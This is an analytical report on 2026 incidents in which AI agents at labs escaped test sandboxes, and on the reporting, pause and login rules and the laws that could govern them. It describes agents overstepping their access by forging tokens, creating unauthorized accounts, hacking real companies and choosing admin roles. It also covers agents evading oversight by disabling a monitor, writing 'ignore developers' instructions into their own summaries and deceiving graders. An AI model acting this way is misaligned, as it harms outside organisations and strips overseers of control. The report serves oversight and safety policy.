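A rough calculation can show how worried they needed to be. Suppose that stopping the test would have cost two days of work, about as long as the July repairs took, and that an escape would cost the company 40 days of halted research. Both figures are assumptions. If stopping were certain to prevent an escape, it would have been worthwhile when the chance of one was above

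2 ÷ 40 = 5%

But stopping the test might not have prevented an escape. When staff stopped the test and repaired the server in July, agents got around the repairs almost at once. If a stop in June had only a one in four chance of leading to a working repair, the threshold would be four times as high, or 20%. Counting the harm to outsiders would lower the threshold.

In June, a responder could reasonably have put the chance of an escape above 5%, because agents built to find security flaws had already crossed one boundary. An estimate of 20% would have been harder to justify, since the sandbox still seemed to contain the agents and most strange behavior in tests leads to nothing serious. Given these estimates, the advice looks like a mistake, but not necessarily an outrageous one.

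However, stopping the test should have seemed like a smaller loss than this calculation assumes. ExploitGym was supposed to measure what each model could do by itself. Once agents could pass each other information, a success was no longer evidence that one agent had solved its task alone, so the results were losing much of their value. Even a responder who saw no danger had a scientific reason to ask the test's owners whether they wanted it to go on.

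Staff may have erred most in treating the decision as a choice between stopping the test and doing nothing. The agents had created unauthorized accounts on the server the previous evening, and staff could have paused the test for an hour while someone checked for them. OpenAI does not say whether anyone considered a pause.

### Did other organizations see it happen?

OpenAI's incident was one of several that became public that summer. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked outside companies in three cases during cybersecurity tests. It attributed all three to Irregular, a contractor that had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's staff did not notice the attacks at first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so they can't have tolerated them as they happened. Anthropic later stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems.

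Meta reported a similar accident involving the same contractor and the same mistake. It had told a model to hack an invented company inside a test environment, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. An employee watching might have seen nothing wrong, because the model appeared to be attacking its assigned target.

An Anthropic model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to accept malicious code into a public project. The developer, who had no part in the test, refused. The Inquirer does not report when the institute's staff noticed or whether they could have intervened sooner, so it isn't clear whether they let the behavior continue or learned of it afterward.

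On June 27, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders investigated it and found the message board, but the test continued. Better monitoring would not have been enough to prevent this. It might have been enough at Anthropic, where staff could have disconnected the tests if they had known about the internet access.

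## What rules should labs set for their own use of agents?

An alert helps only if the people who receive it know when to stop a run and have the authority to do so. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about how they control the agents they use internally, but outsiders can check little of it.

### What labs do now

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehavior and has used cases from it to show what auto mode should block. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Another, asked to "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. A third failed a check before a software release and tried again with an option that skipped the check.

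Auto mode is also the default for all use of Claude Code inside the company. Anthropic describes three actions that it blocked there:

- An agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- An agent tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips.
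- Someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

Anthropic chose which successes to publish. It gives no count of the harmful actions that auto mode let through over the same period.

OpenAI promised larger changes after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's technical report, new controls keep high-risk tests from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except for a restricted cache of web content that some tests need. These tests must run in virtual machines, with independent network limits at the sandbox and the cluster. OpenAI is also extending chain-of-thought monitoring and wants it to cover all work in which a model has tools.

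The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the response teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as an immediate halt, but according to OpenAI's wording, people carry out the pause. The company is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

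OpenAI's September paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. In November, OpenAI added Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI work, to the announcements on its *Safety* page. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and external use. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, automatically stops the work if a model gets online anyway, and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

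Those 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. On July 19, OpenAI's staff began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert. If they spent most of that time investigating and deciding, a faster switch would have saved very little of it. Monitoring can also fail. In October, agents at OpenAI disabled an internal system that watched for misbehavior, as Rao reported in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (2026).

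Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, extends safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Meta's published framework is one of twelve company policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares elements including dangerous capabilities, protection against model theft, and conditions for halting deployment. A lab could follow such a policy closely and still have no rule about whether an engineer's agent may use a colleague's login.

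### Safer settings from the start

The simplest rule is that agents start with a safety check switched on, so that staff have to turn it off themselves. Repeated approval prompts have mostly failed to catch dangerous commands, and auto mode did much better in Anthropic's experiment. But a default protects people only if they keep it, and many Claude Code users turned on bypass mode while manual approval was still the default. A lab that makes ordinary work tedious should therefore expect many of its staff to change the settings.

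Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were getting tired of prompts and drifting toward bypass mode. Auto mode has since blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode works without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

Wrong blocks seem to cause little disruption. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured among its own staff, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would be wrongly blocked about four times, and it can usually find another way to continue. A lab can also forbid a few actions outright. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

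Agents also need their own logins, with access only to what the task requires. In June an agent used the login shared by OpenAI's research runs to get a genuine token. It submitted that token with a forged one, and a flaw in the package server gave it administrator access. Separate logins might not have prevented this, since an agent could have exploited the same flaw with any of them, but they would have made it easier to identify the run responsible and cut off only that run. Removing the shared login in July did not contain the agents, because they found another flaw within days.

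Separate logins for agents take time to create and cancel. If staff have to request each one, some will lend the agent their own, as employees in the shadow security study used colleagues' accounts while they waited for access. A lab can avoid most of this by having its software issue a login when a run starts and cancel it when the run ends.

### A new decision before real data

Permission to use an agent on test data should not carry over to real data. If Summer Yue had made a separate decision about connecting her real inbox, she might have tried the agent on a full-sized copy first.

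A test can also affect real systems without anyone intending it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and gained access to real organizations' systems, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In one run, Claude published a software package that ran on 15 systems belonging to people outside the test. Before publishing it, Claude had reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay", but then concluded that the environment was staged.

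A written description of the environment therefore did harm, because it gave the model a reason to continue. Before a run, someone should take a few minutes to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails. The lab also has to repeat the check during the run, because in OpenAI's case agents failed to get out through the rebuilt server at first but soon succeeded.

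Labs should require a new review only when a change increases how much an agent could damage or disclose, such as connecting it to a live database, an email account or the internet. Renaming a folder or fixing a prompt needs no review. Reviewing every change would take much more time, and researchers might start calling real data "test data" to avoid a review.

### Who can stop a run, and when

People judge a strange action more calmly if they have decided beforehand what would make them stop. Before a run, a researcher could commit in writing to pausing it if an agent uses a login nobody gave it, reaches another machine, contacts agents in other runs or interferes with its own monitoring. What OpenAI's responders found on June 27 would have met two of these conditions, so anyone who wanted to continue would have needed a reason.

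OpenAI's new 30-minute rule makes the same change, because staff now need a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop.

A short pause is worthwhile even when most alerts are false. Suppose it costs one hour of testing, an escape would cost 40 days of halted research, and pausing has a one in four chance of preventing the escape. These are invented figures, like those used earlier to judge the June decision. The pause is worth its cost if the chance that the alert signals an escape is above

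1 ÷ (40 × 24 × 0.25) = 1/240, or about 0.4%

The threshold for a two-day stop was 20%, so a responder could have been right to reject a long stop but still wrong not to pause.

If a monitor raised 20 false alerts a day and each triggered a one-hour pause, the pauses would take up most of the day. Responders would probably start dismissing alerts without investigating, as users do with permission prompts. The lab would need to improve the monitor or narrow the conditions for a pause, and record the change, before staff got used to ignoring alerts.

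Anyone who works on or near a run should be able to pause it, but only a named person should be able to restart it, and only after writing down why. Under OpenAI's narrower plan, responders who are paged may end an experiment, and the company has promised to clarify who can pause activity and who can approve restoring it. Toyota has long let factory workers pull a cord that calls for help and stops the line if nobody solves the problem quickly. There is no comparable public evidence for AI labs, and an idle cluster may cost far more per minute than an idle assembly line.

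Some people will stop runs they don't understand. This does little harm if the run can resume from a saved state and the lab doesn't punish honest mistakes. But stopping at the wrong moment can cause damage, as the early restart probably did to Buck Shlegeris's desktop. A better emergency switch would block new commands from the agent and cut its network access, but let a person decide whether an operation already under way should finish.

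### Reporting harmless oddities

If OpenAI had required staff to report odd agent behavior even when it did no harm, its leaders might have learned before the July restart what one of its teams had seen in May.

Since September, OpenAI has allowed any employee to flag a suspected case of misaligned behavior for safety staff to review. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially ones involving other organizations, take longer. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled.

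This permits staff to report but doesn't require them to, so an engineer who finds an odd event amusing or routine can still say nothing. The process also deals mainly with informing the public rather than passing warnings between teams.

The first six cases OpenAI published show why small oddities are worth collecting. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries of earlier work, including some to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, models uploaded task data to public file-hosting sites in October and January without asking the user. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the six reports cover behavior OpenAI had observed in the previous six months. If these dates are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the October upload.

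Reviewing a report of every oddity would take a lot of staff time. If 1,000 employees each reported one a week and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 167 hours a week, or about four people working full-time. To reduce this, a model could sort the reports first, and the lab could require reports only for certain kinds of agent behavior, such as using an unexpected login, leaving the sandbox or hiding an action. Filing a report should take less than a minute, with the session log attached automatically.

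### What aviation can teach labs about near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a Virginia mountain on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not hear about it.

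The next year, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program for reporting such events. Pilots had reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents.

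Pilots, controllers and others have since filed more than two million reports. This is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes when it is safe. It's much harder to tell how many crashes the reports prevented, because aircraft and training improved over the same decades, and because voluntary reports don't show how often a mistake occurs.

The program also depends on people recognizing that something was wrong. The pilots who crashed at Bedford had little reason to report skipping a check, because skipping it had become routine. A lab should therefore read a random sample of agent logs, including sessions nobody flagged.

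Blame-free review protects someone who made an honest mistake and promptly reported it, but it need not cover hiding an event or repeatedly disabling a sandbox after a warning. Reviewers should consider what would have happened with worse luck, since people tend to judge a lucky escape almost as favorably as a success.

A lab could copy the most important feature of the aviation program by sending reports to a group that has no power over the reporter's job and no deadline to meet. OpenAI's appeal to senior leaders doesn't do this, because those leaders may have to choose between acting on a report and avoiding a delay.

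### The October dismissals

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made other employees less willing to raise concerns, whatever the company's reasons. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said it fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after finding that they had violated policies on sensitive information. It said the firings were "not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not explain further. Korbak said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job.

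Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They write that they followed the company's norms at the time, and that OpenAI was developing policies for the investigation as it went along. They also say that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it within minutes. OpenAI has not said what part this incident played, but if the company held it against Wang, colleagues could conclude that admitting a mistake is dangerous.

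The public evidence doesn't show which side is right. The letter gives no example of a current employee who kept quiet because of the dismissals, and the people warning about fear inside the company no longer work there. But employees decide whether to speak up based on what they think will happen to them, and OpenAI's brief explanation leaves them to guess what that would be.

The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. That would help under either account. If the three broke clear rules, the company could point to those rules, and if the rules were unclear, others need better ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

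### Staff experiments at home

A lab has a strong reason to care what an employee's agent does on a computer that can log in to the lab's servers, as Shlegeris's laptop may have been able to do. It has little reason to care about the loss of the employee's personal files, such as holiday photos.

A sensible policy would let staff experiment freely on a machine or account with no work logins, work data or colleagues' messages. The lab could lend them a spare computer or pay for a virtual machine, which would cost little compared with a researcher's time. Staff who discover that an agent could have reached a work account should be able to report it and replace the login without being punished.

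Enforcing such a policy by monitoring personal computers would be intrusive, and people could avoid it by buying another computer. The lab can do more by issuing logins that expire quickly and work only on computers it manages. This would inconvenience people who do legitimate work from home, so they would need managed computers good enough for the job.

### Lost speed, lost research and workarounds

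The most obvious objection to safety rules is that they slow a lab down while its competitors keep going. eWeek lists slower training cycles among the effects of OpenAI's reforms, and OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that safeguards should affect its pace.

However, not every rule slows work down. Among companies that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes for review. Some of that difference may exist because busier or more enthusiastic programmers chose auto mode, but it still makes a large slowdown unlikely. Separate logins and a quick network check should also take little time once the lab has automated them. Pausing large runs causes the most delay, especially at a lab that gets many false alarms.

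Researchers can also object that stopping an agent prevents them from collecting the most interesting evidence. If OpenAI had ended the test in June, METR and Redwood Research could not have studied how hundreds of agents organized an attack in July. But some of that knowledge came from harm to Hugging Face, which had not agreed to bear it.

The research rarely requires so much exposure. IST found that in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, someone had disabled some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a way to reach the internet. A test of hacking ability may need the filters off, but it usually doesn't need internet access or a lack of monitoring, although the UK institute had deliberately allowed internet access. A lab that wants to see what an agent does next can often save the state of the run and continue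 with a copy in a sealed environment, though the agent may behave differently if it notices the change.

If the rules are too strict, staff will work around them. Someone who has to wait a week for a sandbox may run the agent on a personal laptop, where the lab can't monitor it. A lab can watch for this by counting requests for exceptions and asking staff which rules waste their time. When many people need the same exception, the rule is probably wrong. Loosening it openly is safer than letting staff work around it in private, as long as reviewers compare the new rule with the original standard and not just the latest exception.

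Safer rules may lead people to give agents more access, which would offset some of the added protection. The lab should therefore set limits on both what an agent can access and how often it fails.

### When watching becomes neglect

A researcher can be right to let an agent continue after it does something nobody requested. Redwood Research and METR exist partly to study how models misbehave, and a researcher who stops every run at the first oddity will learn less. Letting the agent continue is legitimate when the researcher has a question that the next few minutes could answer, has limited the possible loss to things whose owners accept the risk, and can stop the agent before it goes further. A researcher who doesn't know what the agent can reach, or who gives the people it could harm no say, is being negligent.

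| What the agent does | Legitimate observation | Neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Starts an unrequested upgrade | On a spare machine with a backup | On a server that colleagues are using |
| Finds a login nobody gave it | The researcher planted it, and it opens nothing | It opens a real account |
| Leaves messages for other agents | In a sealed copy of the system | In a shared system, with nobody assigned to watch |
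| Contacts an outside company | The company is simulated | The company is real |

Shlegeris's decision falls between the two. He could accept the loss of his own desktop, but he had not made sure that the agent would stay on that machine. Running the agent for amusement would have been harmless on a disconnected spare computer.

OpenAI's June decision looks closer to neglect, because other research depended on the package server and the agents had already found a route beyond it. The responders might have had a good reason to continue, such as a plan to watch the agents closely. If so, OpenAI could publish it. A decision to continue is justified only if someone has limited the damage, whether the motive is amusement, curiosity or a serious purpose.

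### Do the laws cover unreleased models?

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, goes furthest in regulating labs' internal use of AI. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their most powerful models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of these risks. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

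The duty to report incidents is narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from the theft or loss of control of a model. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it.

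The Hugging Face break-in might therefore not qualify. Nobody died, and the known damage appears to be far below $1 billion. A regulator could argue that the agents' attempts to deceive automated graders count, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. But the regulator would also have to show that the deception increased catastrophic risk. The quieter events of May and June would almost certainly fall outside the law, even though those were the ones that could have given a warning.

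OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties in California and the European Union. It applies to released models and, "in some cases internally," to risks from models evading oversight. OpenAI also promises to investigate incidents that employees escalate. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on May 28, two days after agents first used the package server to reach the internet.

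SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain safety employees who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with the power to act. It requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients it covers, so a researcher who shares a concern with one may have to rely on the company's own policies for protection.

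New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. New York agreed to amend the law to follow California's approach more closely, so it probably leaves out many of the same minor warnings that California's law does.

The European Union sets stricter duties for models on the market but leaves a larger gap before release. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. These duties apply once a company places a model on the market, as Constantin notes. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before that point. The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face may therefore be exempt from reporting, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, is easier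 to bring under the rules because OpenAI sells a version of it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish what engineers asked of agents in such incidents and what the agents did. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls on governments to impose safety and security requirements on developers. A law could close much of the reporting gap by requiring confidential reports whenever an agent leaves its test environment or uses a login without permission, even if the model is not for sale and no one is harmed. Regulators would receive many more trivial reports, but they would have a chance to hear about an incident like the message board in May before one like the break-in in July.
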